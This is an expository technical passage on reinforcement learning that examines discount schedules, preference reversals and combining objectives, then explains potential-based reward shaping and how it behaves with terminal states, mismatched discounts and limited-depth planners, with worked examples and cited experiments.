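In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) go further and argue that discounting is the wrong framework for continuing tasks such as routing internet packets or managing a warehouse's stock. Their argument concerns agents that use function approximation, which means they rely on something more compact, such as a neural network, because they cannot store a separate choice for every state.

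With discounting, a policy usually counts as optimal if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can choose freely in each state, but a network may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one may do better from some states and worse from others. Knox illustrates this with a grid where one policy is better from a yellow cell and another from an aqua cell. In such cases, the best policy the network can represent is undefined until someone decides how much weight to give each state.

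Naik and colleagues consider the obvious ways to decide. Counting only the starting states gives too much importance to the beginning of an endless task, since the agent may never return to them. The alternative is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it in the long run. But then the expected reward is the same at every future step, namely the average reward r̄, and the discounted total is

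r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1−γ).

The discount now multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it does not change their ranking. In Knox's example with γ = 0.3, the left loop scores 0.71 by this measure and the right loop scores 1.43. But a planner at the starting state with the same γ goes left. Choosing the action with the highest discounted value in each state therefore does not reliably maximise the average, and changing γ changes the problem the agent is solving.

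Raising γ towards 1 would fix this in principle, because of Blackwell's theorem. Naik and colleagues argue that the γ required depends on the environment and is hard to estimate in advance, and that most learning algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. They recommend maximising average reward directly. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) extends this argument, stating that high discount factors work best when the gap in value between the best action and the next best is large. This gap may collapse over long horizons, as it did in the two-loop calculation.

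The main objection fails for a planner that has an accurate model and works out the best action in each state it reaches, because an optimal policy then exists in the ordinary sense. The objection still applies when the planner relies on a learned value function, as most large systems do. Grand-Clément and Petrik partly answer the claim that nobody can know the threshold in advance, since their bound needs only a few facts about the size of the problem. But with values like 1 − 10⁻¹⁸, this answer is of little practical help. Their criticisms of average reward are stronger, because an agent that ignores every temporary loss is also not what most people want.

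### Hyperbolic discounting and preference reversal

Rewards don't have to be discounted by the same factor γ at each step. Studies suggest that the choices of people and animals better fit hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward after t steps the weight 1/(1+kt). With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, dropping quickly at first and then leveling off.

Hyperbolic discounting can reverse an agent's preference merely because time passes. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus et al., 2019) gives the example of a stranger who offers a choice between some money and a slightly larger sum later. Moghimi and colleagues use $1 at time t and $1.10 one step later. The agent values the first at 1/(1+t) and the second at 1.1/(2+t), which are equal at t = 9. It prefers to wait for the $1.10 when t is greater than 9, but prefers the $1 once t falls below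 9. With exponential discounting, the preference never changes as time passes, because it depends only on whether γ is above 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

Ali (2023), in *Non-exponential Reward Discounting in Reinforcement Learning*, summarises a respectable argument for hyperbolic discounting: a known, constant risk of termination implies exponential discounting, and an unknown risk implies some other schedule. Suppose the risk is constant at a rate λ per step, but the agent knows only that λ has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The chance of surviving for t steps is then the average of e^(−λt) over that distribution, which equals the hyperbolic function 1/(1+t).

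But such an agent has no reason to reverse its preference. Its survival so far is evidence that the risk is low, and in the model of *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) its estimate of λ falls as time passes. An agent offered $1 at step 20 or $1.10 at step 21 prefers the $1.10 from the start. If it reaches step 20 and updates its beliefs, it puts the chance of surviving one more step at 21/22, so the $1.10 is worth $1.05 and it still waits. It switches to the $1 only if it restarts the discount schedule at step 20, as if it had learned nothing, and so values the $1.10 at 55 cents.

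*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example of how an agent can abandon its plan when its discount schedule restarts at each step. The agent can buy a gym membership (−1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (+30). It can also go home at any point before exercising, for a reward of 0. From the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once the agent is at the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

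The agent's behavior depends on how it plans. A "resolute" planner sticks to its original preferences and exercises. A "naïve" one buys the membership, goes home, and is left with −1, which is worse than not starting. A "sophisticated" planner foresees that it would leave the gym and doesn't buy the membership.

The sophisticated planner would do better if it could commit itself in advance. Suppose it can sign a contract that fines it 2 for leaving the gym early. Once at the gym, it values leaving at −2 and exercising at −1 overall, so it exercises and never pays the fine. At the start, it values signing at 1 and staying at home at 0, so it signs. A planner with such a discount schedule therefore has a reason to remove options from its later self. This is worth watching for when testing an agent, because a commitment that keeps the agent to its plan may also prevent its operator from changing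 the plan.

Strotz showed in 1955 that if the weights on future rewards depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only schedule that never causes preference reversals. Even a small departure from it is enough to cause them. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits to Laibson, adds one extra drop in weight between the present and the next step and is exponential after that. Sophisticated agents with these preferences save too little compared with exponential ones. A discount that varies with the state is less troublesome, because the Bellman equation and value iteration still work under a condition found by Stachurski and Zhang.

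Much of the recent work studies how to compute good policies for general schedules. Moghimi and colleagues point out that Fedus and colleagues trained agents with hyperbolic discounting but used policies that ignore elapsed time, although the best policy depends on it. Moghimi and colleagues' method works backwards from a known final step to find the best plan as judged at the start, so it is resolute in Skalse and Abate's sense. They report clear improvements on Atari games. For tasks without an end, they follow the chosen schedule up to a planning horizon and then switch to an ordinary γ, with a proven limit on the loss. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) instead looks for equilibrium policies, which take the agent's later preferences into account. In a simulated resource problem where the agent's impatience fluctuates, this method had smaller errors than the alternatives tested.

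Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting can make an agent choose a nearer or a more distant target, depending on its attitude to risk, as an example from Moghimi and colleagues shows. An agent on a grid commits to one of six targets, which differ in distance and risk. The nearest gives a reward of 40 or 0 with equal probability, and the next gives 70 or 0, also with equal probability, two steps later. An agent that maximises expected discounted reward chooses the second target under exponential discounting with γ = 0.8 (17.9 against 16), but the nearest under hyperbolic discounting (10 against 8.75). A moderately risk-averse agent instead switches from the third target to the fifth, because hyperbolic weights fall more slowly at long delays and the distant targets are safer.

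### Fixed deadlines and moving horizons

A designer can also replace gradual discounting with a cutoff, counting every reward before it fully and ignoring every reward after it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) notes that this is consistent over time if the cutoff is a fixed lifetime, but not if it is the end of a fixed-length window that slides forward.

For example, an agent might face a prize that it can collect only once and that grows by 1 for each step it waits. With a deadline at step 100, the agent waits until then and collects 100. With a moving window of 20 steps, it always plans to collect the prize at the end of the window, but the window moves forward with every step, so it never collects anything. With γ = 0.99, it would collect after about 100 steps, as planned. Logging the agent's plan at each step and comparing it with its later actions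 can reveal this kind of inconsistency. In a predictable environment with an accurate model, an agent that keeps departing from its own plans probably has an inconsistent discount schedule.

Deadlines have a different fault: the planner ignores any harm that occurs after them. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 now and causes a harm of 10 after 20 steps. With a deadline at step 100, the planner refuses this action up to step 80 and takes it at every opportunity from step 81. If the planner instead always looks only 19 steps ahead, it takes the action throughout. The deadline at least confines the damage to a known period, in which a designer can take precautions.

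A fixed deadline avoids reversals because it weights rewards by date rather than by delay, so the relative weight of steps 50 and 60 is the same whenever the agent considers them. Other schedules can also weight rewards by date. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, let the discount function change with the agent's age and characterise which of these schedules are consistent. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* discusses a weight that falls as a power of the date. With weights of 1/k² for step k, an agent at step 100 has about half of its remaining weight beyond step 200, and an agent at step 10,000 has about half beyond step 20,000. The agent's effective horizon grows with its age, so the designer doesn't have to fix one in advance. This addresses the objection in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that every effective horizon is too short for some task.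 The drawback is that the agent is short-sighted early on, when it may be able to do the most damage.

### Combining objectives with different discounts

Reversals can appear even when every objective uses ordinary exponential discounting. Adding objectives with different discounts generally breaks the condition about time in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, as the previous section mentioned. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows how this can lead to the worst available outcome.

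In his example, an agent chooses between work and play at each step. Play is worth 0.5, with a discount of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work is worth 0.3, with a discount of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

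The best plan is to play once and then work. The next day the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and puts off work for another day. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proves that the problem in this example is general. When objectives have different discounts, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can meet all of his requirements. The individual and combined preferences must satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and be consistent over time. If two options are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination. Every objective must have some influence, and the method of combining them must work for any set of objectives.

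A theorem of Harsanyi's implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. The same future, evaluated one step earlier, is worth w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. The agent ranks futures the same way at both times only if the two sums are proportional, which requires γ₁ = γ₂.

In Pitis's solution, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount after each step. After one step of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Playing once more before working is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, and starting work immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. The agent goes to work, as planned, and the weights then shift further in favour of work. The reward now depends on history, but the state needs only one extra number per objective to track it. A household robot serving two people with different degrees of patience would also need to track these weights, unless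 its designer gave both people the same discount.

The example is also relevant to Naik and colleagues' proposal to evaluate fixed policies by their long-run average. An agent that does this works forever, for a value of 3.00. Pitis objects that playing once would raise the value to 3.20 and hurt nobody. Such a gain does not change an average over an infinite future, just as the wrecked stock did not.

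Changing the weights makes the agent consistent by letting its preferences at the first step determine all later choices, which works poorly if people's preferences change. Pitis suggests letting the influence of past preferences fade gradually. In a version where the agent comes to value an occasional break, ignoring past preferences gives the first step a value of 2.64 out of a possible 3.20. With a fading factor of 0.9 per step, the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then takes a break every ten steps, and the first step has a value of 3.11. Pitis leaves open which discount the combined objective should have, and warns against choosing one just because it seems to work.

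## Adding shaping rewards without changing the best plan

A correct task reward can still give an agent very little guidance. If the reward in a maze is 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere, an agent that learns from experience gets no useful signal until it happens to reach the exit. Designers therefore add shaping rewards, and the obvious choice is a bonus for progress.

### How a progress bonus pays for going in circles

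Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned rewards on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other.

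Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a line of four states leading to a goal. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, going back and forth indefinitely yields more total reward than reaching the goal, as it did in Knox's maze.

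Discounting can hide this fault. If we repeat the calculation with γ = 0.99, reaching the goal is the better choice, but above about 0.995 the agent does better by going back and forth forever. A designer who tested the bonus at 0.99 and later raised γ to 0.999 would get an agent that never reaches the goal.

The same thing happens in training. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) put an agent in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid, with the goal in the bottom right, and rewarded it for every move right or down. Its performance got worse over time as it discovered that it could repeat the rewarded moves.

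The fix in Klassen's example is to subtract 3 for every step in the wrong direction. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4, so a round trip totals −2, the same as before the designer added shaping rewards.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and for each move from s to s′ adds the shaping reward

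F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Shaping of this form leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chooses. To see why, take a trajectory through the states s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ and add up its shaping rewards, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂).

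The terms for s₁ and s₂ each appear twice with opposite signs and cancel, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). For a trajectory of T steps, the same cancellation leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total is then −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore subtracts Φ(s₀) from the return of every trajectory that starts in s₀, so their order stays the same.

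Klassen also sets out a proof that uses the Bellman equation. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E stands for the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) on the right:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

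This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of Q. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The same identity holds for any fixed policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

A single step can still earn a positive shaping reward, even if it is part of a loop. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that people sometimes overlook this. The theorem only rules out a loop that raises the agent's total above what another policy can get.

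### What "necessary" means in the theorem

Ng and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes to the reward guaranteed not to lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (the Markov decision process). For any bonus that isn't potential-based, there is some environment and some task reward for which the bonus makes a worse policy look best, though this may not happen in the designer's actual environment.

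Suppose every route to a goal crosses the same bridge, and a designer adds a reward of 5 for the first crossing. Without discounting, every trajectory that reaches the goal gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't affect the choice between routes. A designer who knows the environment can therefore use a wider range of bonuses, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. But such a bonus stays harmless only while that knowledge is correct. If a second route that avoids the bridge opens later, the bonus may make the agent cross the bridge even when the new route is shorter.

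The distinction matters for rewards written by language models, which often contain bonuses of this kind. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that its generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best plan because they are not required to take the potential form. A one-time bonus for a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which trajectory is best. Bonuses that recur at every step are more dangerous in tasks that end, because they can make an agent stall.

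### Ending a trajectory with zero potential

When a trajectory ends at step T, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, and it depends on the agent's final state. It has the same effect as an extra reward of γΦ(s_T) on the last step.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which shaping changes the best plan. From a state with potential 0, an agent can enter either of two terminal states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has potential 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, entering the first state gives a total of 1000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

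The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops. The shaping total is then −Φ(s₀) for every trajectory, as in the endless case. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the last shaping reward to zero instead, but the total then still includes the potential of the state just before the end, which also depends on the agent's choices.

Setting the potential to zero at the goal can produce rewards that look strange. An agent that has collected 90 in shaping rewards on the way to the goal may receive about −90 when it enters. A designer who sees this in a log and removes it as a bug puts the leftover term back.

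Time limits need the same treatment, since they also stop a trajectory, in whatever state the agent happens to be. That state can keep its usual potential in trajectories that merely pass through it. How much a mistake matters here depends on the discount and the limit. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, about 4% of the final potential is left over, but with a limit of 20 steps it is 82%. (Planners that stop searching after a few steps have a similar leftover, which the next section covers.)

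The terminal condition also explains why adding a constant to every reward made the car at the intersection stall or crash. In a discounted task that never ends, a bonus of c per step is potential-based, because giving every state the potential −c/(1−γ) makes the shaping reward exactly c. If the task can end, the potential has to rise to zero on the last step, so the bonus for that step must be c/(1−γ) instead of c. At γ = 0.99, that is 100 times the ordinary bonus. Without this larger bonus, an agent that finishes loses all the bonuses it could have collected by continuing.

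### Using the same discount for shaping and planning

The cancellation works only if the γ in the shaping formula equals the agent's discount factor. Designers can easily omit γ by mistake, because Φ(s′) − Φ(s) looks like the natural way to reward progress.

In an invented example, an agent plans with γ = 0.99 and stands next to a goal worth 10. Its current state has a potential of 100, and the goal, which ends the task, has a potential of 0. The agent can enter the goal or wait where it is.

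With correct shaping, each step of waiting gives a reward of 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1, so waiting forever gives a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. Entering the goal gives 10 + 0 − 100 = −90, which is better by 10, just as it was without shaping. If the designer instead uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, waiting gives 0 and entering still gives −90, so the agent waits forever.

| Shaping reward per step | Wait forever | Enter the goal | Planner's choice |
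|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | Enter |
| 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −100 | −90 | Enter |
| 0.992Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −80 | −90 | Wait |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | −90 | Wait |

The third row shows that a mismatch of 0.002 is enough to change the best plan. This is partly because the potential is large, since the error grows with the size of Φ while the goal is worth only 10.

With negative potentials, the same mistake can make an agent destroy itself. Suppose Φ is minus the number of steps to the goal, and an agent 50 steps away is next to lava, which ends the task with a reward of 0. If the designer uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, stepping into the lava raises the potential from −50 to 0 and gives the agent 50 immediately. Walking to the goal gives it 1 on each of 50 steps, worth 39.5 after discounting, and the goal itself adds 6.1, for a total of 45.6. The planner therefore chooses the lava.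 With correct shaping, the agent receives exactly 50 from the potentials either way, so walking to the goal is better by 6.1.

The shaping formula must use what Knox calls the algorithm discount, which is the one the agent plans with. An engineer who changes this discount, or halves the time step and replaces γ with its square root, has to change the shaping too. To catch most of these faults, the engineer can add up the discounted shaping rewards along any logged trajectory that has ended and check that the total is −Φ(s₀). An agent that heads straight for the goal but stops just short of it is another sign of a mismatch.

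### Shaping as a first guess at the value

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) examines what shaping changes in Q-learning when it leaves the best policy alone. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated returns for each state and action and corrects them after every step. The paper compares two learners. One starts with some table of estimates and receives shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for each state s.

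Given the same experiences, the two learners make identical corrections to their estimates. The first learner's reward includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the second learner's estimates for the next and current states include Φ(s′) and Φ(s), which contribute the same terms to each correction. Their estimates for any action in state s always differ by Φ(s). Because this difference is the same for every action in a state, the learners behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as nearly all common methods do.

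A potential is therefore a first guess at the value function. For a small table, Wiewiora recommends entering the guess as the initial values and leaving the rewards unchanged. Likewise, running value iteration on the shaped rewards from a starting estimate of zero is equivalent to running it on the original rewards from a starting estimate of Φ. A planner that continues until the estimates settle therefore gets the same plan with or without shaping, but gets it sooner with shaping if the guess was good.

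The best choice of potential is the original task's optimal value function, which makes the optimal value of every state in the shaped task zero. In one experiment, Ng and colleagues had an agent cross a grid with a reward of −1 per step. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential, which is a rough estimate of the remaining total reward. In a version where the agent had to collect flags in order, the potential also depended on how many flags the agent already had.

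In tasks where the agent has to find a goal, a poor guess can make the search much slower. Wiewiora cites results showing that starting estimates below the true values can make the search time exponential in the number of states and actions, while estimates above them keep it polynomial if nothing is random.

### Potentials that change over time

Designers often want to revise a potential as they or the agent learn more. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this preserves the best policy if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters:

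F = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s).

The cancellation then still works, because the shaping reward uses the same version of a state's potential when the agent leaves as when it entered. It would fail if both terms on each step used the latest version. For example, if an agent entered a state while the state's potential was 0, and somebody raised it to 5 before the agent left, the shaping reward would subtract 5 that it had never added.

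*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that interprets images and text to keep improving a potential throughout training, relying on Devlin and Kudenko's result. Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends on the agent's own estimates or experience, the guarantee covers a larger process whose state includes them, which doesn't imply that the best policy for the original task is unchanged.

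Many algorithms also store old steps and learn from them again later. If a program recalculates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential for the state it left, the potentials no longer cancel. Recalculating both with the latest potential function restores the correct form, but each revision of that function then slightly changes the agent's learning problem.

Bonuses for exploring unfamiliar states are hard to write as potentials, but a designer can make them harmless by subtracting them later. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every bonus before the end of the episode, scaled up to offset the discount. At γ = 0.99, for instance, a bonus of 1 becomes a subtraction of 1.65 if it is made 50 steps later. A later method by the same group corrects the bonus using the agent's own value estimates. It kept the benefit of exploration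 on Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard Atari game, where the earlier corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. The later method's guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies.

### Potentials for actions and the dispute over advice

People often find it easier to say what an agent should do than how good each state is. Wiewiora and two colleagues proposed assigning potentials to pairs of states and actions, with the shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The intermediate terms in the sum cancel as before, but the term left over is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. Suppose going left is worth 5 and going right is worth 6, and their potentials are 0 and 3. After shaping, left is still worth 5 but right is worth only 3, so an agent that picks the higher value goes left. To pick the better action, the agent has to add the potentials back before comparing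 values.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to make this work for any advice expressed as an ordinary reward. Their method learns the potential as a second value function, using the advice with its sign reversed. Once the potential has settled, the shaping reward equals the advice on average. They calculated that the agent's values were off only by the potential's starting values, so an agent whose potentials all started at zero would need no correction. In their grid experiment, the same advice that had trapped the other agent sped up learning considerably.

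Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in this argument. The starting potential is the right correction only for the first state and action. At every later step t, the values are off by the current potential Φ_t, which is no longer zero.

They tested this on a 2 × 2 grid with a goal worth 1 and advice that gave a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. With γ = 0.3, the agent using Harutyunyan and colleagues' method failed to converge to the shortest route, even with more exploration. This is expected if the shaping reward equals the advice, because going back and forth next to the goal is then worth 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10, while entering the goal is worth only 1. The original experiments used only helpful advice, so they could not have revealed the problem.

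Behboudian and colleagues' objection seems decisive. A shaping reward that reproduces any advice on average cannot also leave every best policy unchanged for an agent that always picks the action with the highest value, because some advice favours a different policy. Adding back the current potential restores the right policy but removes the benefit of the advice. Even with good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one without advice.

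Their own alternative doesn't change the reward. The agent adds the advice to its estimates when choosing actions, with a weight that falls to zero during training. This worked with both good and bad advice, but they tuned how quickly the weight fell separately for each. On the small grid, it fell ten times faster for the bad advice. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tune the weight this way.

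### Learning speed and early deaths in MiniGrid

According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential can slow learning, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much damage a potential can do even when the optimal policy doesn't change. They ran 160 training runs in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and preregistered their main comparisons.

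The agent has to cross a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line with a single opening. In one task the line is a wall, and in the other it is lava, which ends the episode with a reward of 0. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around it. Each episode lasts at most 324 steps, and γ is 0.99.

They compared two potentials. One was minus the straight-line distance to the goal and the other minus the length of the shortest path around obstacles, each scaled to −1 at the start. They also tested a bonus that pays for getting closer to the goal in a straight line but charges nothing for moving away. These are the results for the lava task, with ten runs in each condition:

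| Shaping | Average success during training (7 × 7 / 5 × 5 view) | Early episodes ending in lava (7 × 7 / 5 × 5 view) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 / 0.44 | 23% / 19% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 / 0.45 | 53% / 58% |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 / 0.79 | 29% / 43% |
| Bonus without a charge | 0.00 / not tested | 8% / not tested |

None of the 20 runs using the bonus without a charge learned, including ten on the wall task, and the agents went round in loops in almost every episode. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including turns, and is worth up to about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, about as much as reaching the goal. This agent also had the fewest early deaths, so a low death rate alone is weak evidence that an agent is learning.

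The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task because the agent's main difficulty was finding the opening, and this potential points towards it. Its advantage over no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed in this task. But a designer needs a map to calculate the shortest path, and with a reliable map they could often compute the route directly.

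Both potentials increased early deaths because of the terminal condition. The potentials are negative, so entering any terminal state, including lava, raises the potential to zero and immediately rewards the agent. With the straight-line potential, stepping into lava halfway to the goal gives a reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode, shaping adds the same total whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so lava is never the best plan, but an untrained agent hasn't learned this yet. The straight line to the goal may also lead through the lava, which could explain why that potential was the more dangerous of the two.

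In the wall task, agents already did well without shaping, and shaping could hurt their performance. With the smaller view, three of the ten agents using the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned, while all ten without shaping learned. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the negative potential was rewarding these agents for standing still, since each wasted step gives a reward of (1 − γ) times the remaining distance. They added 1 to the potential so that wasted steps would be penalized instead, but two of ten agents still never learned, and the cause remains unknown.

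These figures come from two small tasks and one learning algorithm at its default settings, so they may not carry over exactly to other systems. An exact planner would avoid the lava under either potential because it compares whole trajectories. But for a learning agent, especially a physical robot, the early deaths are real losses even if the final policy is perfect.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential next to the lava to keep the agent away. This made no detectable difference to learning, and 56% of early episodes ended in lava, about as many as before. The opening is in the same row as the lava, so the lower potential also discouraged the agent from using the only way through. Even better placement could not have made lava any worse for the agent's total return, because any reward that a potential subtracts on one step is added back by the end of the episode. If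 a designer wants death to be worse than a missed goal, the penalty has to go in the task reward.

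## Shaping rewards for planners that look only a few steps ahead

The guarantee that a potential leaves the best plan unchanged assumes that the planner follows each trajectory to its end, or far enough for discounting to make later rewards negligible. Most planners can't do that, because the number of branches grows exponentially with depth. With three actions per step, ten steps produce 59,049 branches. When a planner stops earlier, shaping changes its choices, and a good potential improves them.

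### Shaping as a score for the last state searched

Suppose a planner searches d steps ahead, from the present state s₀ to a state s_d. The shaping rewards along the branch cancel as before, so the branch's total is

(discounted task rewards for d steps) + γ^d Φ(s_d) − Φ(s₀).

Every branch starts in s₀, so the last term doesn't affect the choice, but the middle term does because the branches end in different states. The planner ranks branches as if it had added up the unshaped rewards and scored the final state with Φ.

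Chess programs do the same when they look a few moves ahead and score the resulting position, a method that goes back to Claude Shannon in 1950. The usual name is leaf evaluation, since the last states are the leaves of the search tree. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (2011), prove that every leaf evaluation has an equivalent potential and vice versa. (A person's approval can also take the place of the score, as a later section explains.)

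The rule that the potential is zero at the end of a trajectory applies only where the task itself ends. If a designer also set it to zero wherever the search stops, shaping would add the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to every branch, so the planner would choose as if there were no shaping.

The ideal score is the optimal value function V*, because it equals the reward that the planner would have found by searching on. One step of search is then enough. With Φ = V*, the planner scores action a in state s as

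E[R + γV*(s′)] − V*(s).

By the Bellman equation, the first part is the expected return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. The action with the highest score is therefore optimal.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent goes left or right twice, then may collect one more reward on the third step, which a depth-2 planner can't see. That third reward is the V* of the last state searched.

| Branch | Rewards searched | Third reward | Score without Φ | Score with Φ = V* |
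|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 2, 1 | 0 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Left, right | 2, 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 3.62 |
| Right, left | 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 8.10 |
| Right, right | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Without Φ, the planner goes left, and even if it replans after the first step, it can no longer get more than 3.62. With Φ, it adds 0.81 × 10 to the third branch and goes right. A depth-1 planner with the same Φ does equally well. The best continuation is worth 1.8 after a left turn and 9 after a right turn, so this planner compares 2 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 3.62 for left with 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for right.

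The potential doesn't have to be accurate. If the other values are right, the depth-2 planner chooses correctly as long as Φ gives the state just before the reward of 10 a value above about 4.5.

### The optimal reward problem

If a limited planner can do better with a reward other than the task reward, a designer may as well look for the reward that makes it do best. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, states this as

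R* = the reward R that maximises E[task return of the agent when it plans with R].

Singh and colleagues posed the problem in 2009 for animals, with evolution as the designer. The agent tries to maximise R*, while the designer still measures success by the task reward. If the task reward is among the candidates, an agent given R* does at least as well as one given the task reward. An agent with no limits gains nothing from R*, since it already behaves optimally when given the task reward.

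Sorg tested this with a simulated bird on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears in one of the other two. The task reward is 1 per worm. From some positions the bird needs to look 8 steps ahead to see any reward. From there, a planner that looks fewer steps ahead rates all its actions equally and picks at random.

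The designed reward combined the reward for eating with a bonus of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus makes the bird patrol places it hasn't visited recently. Sorg searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9. The designed reward did at least as well as the task reward at every depth. It had no advantage at depth 0, where the bird doesn't plan, or at depth 8, where the bird can always see the worm.

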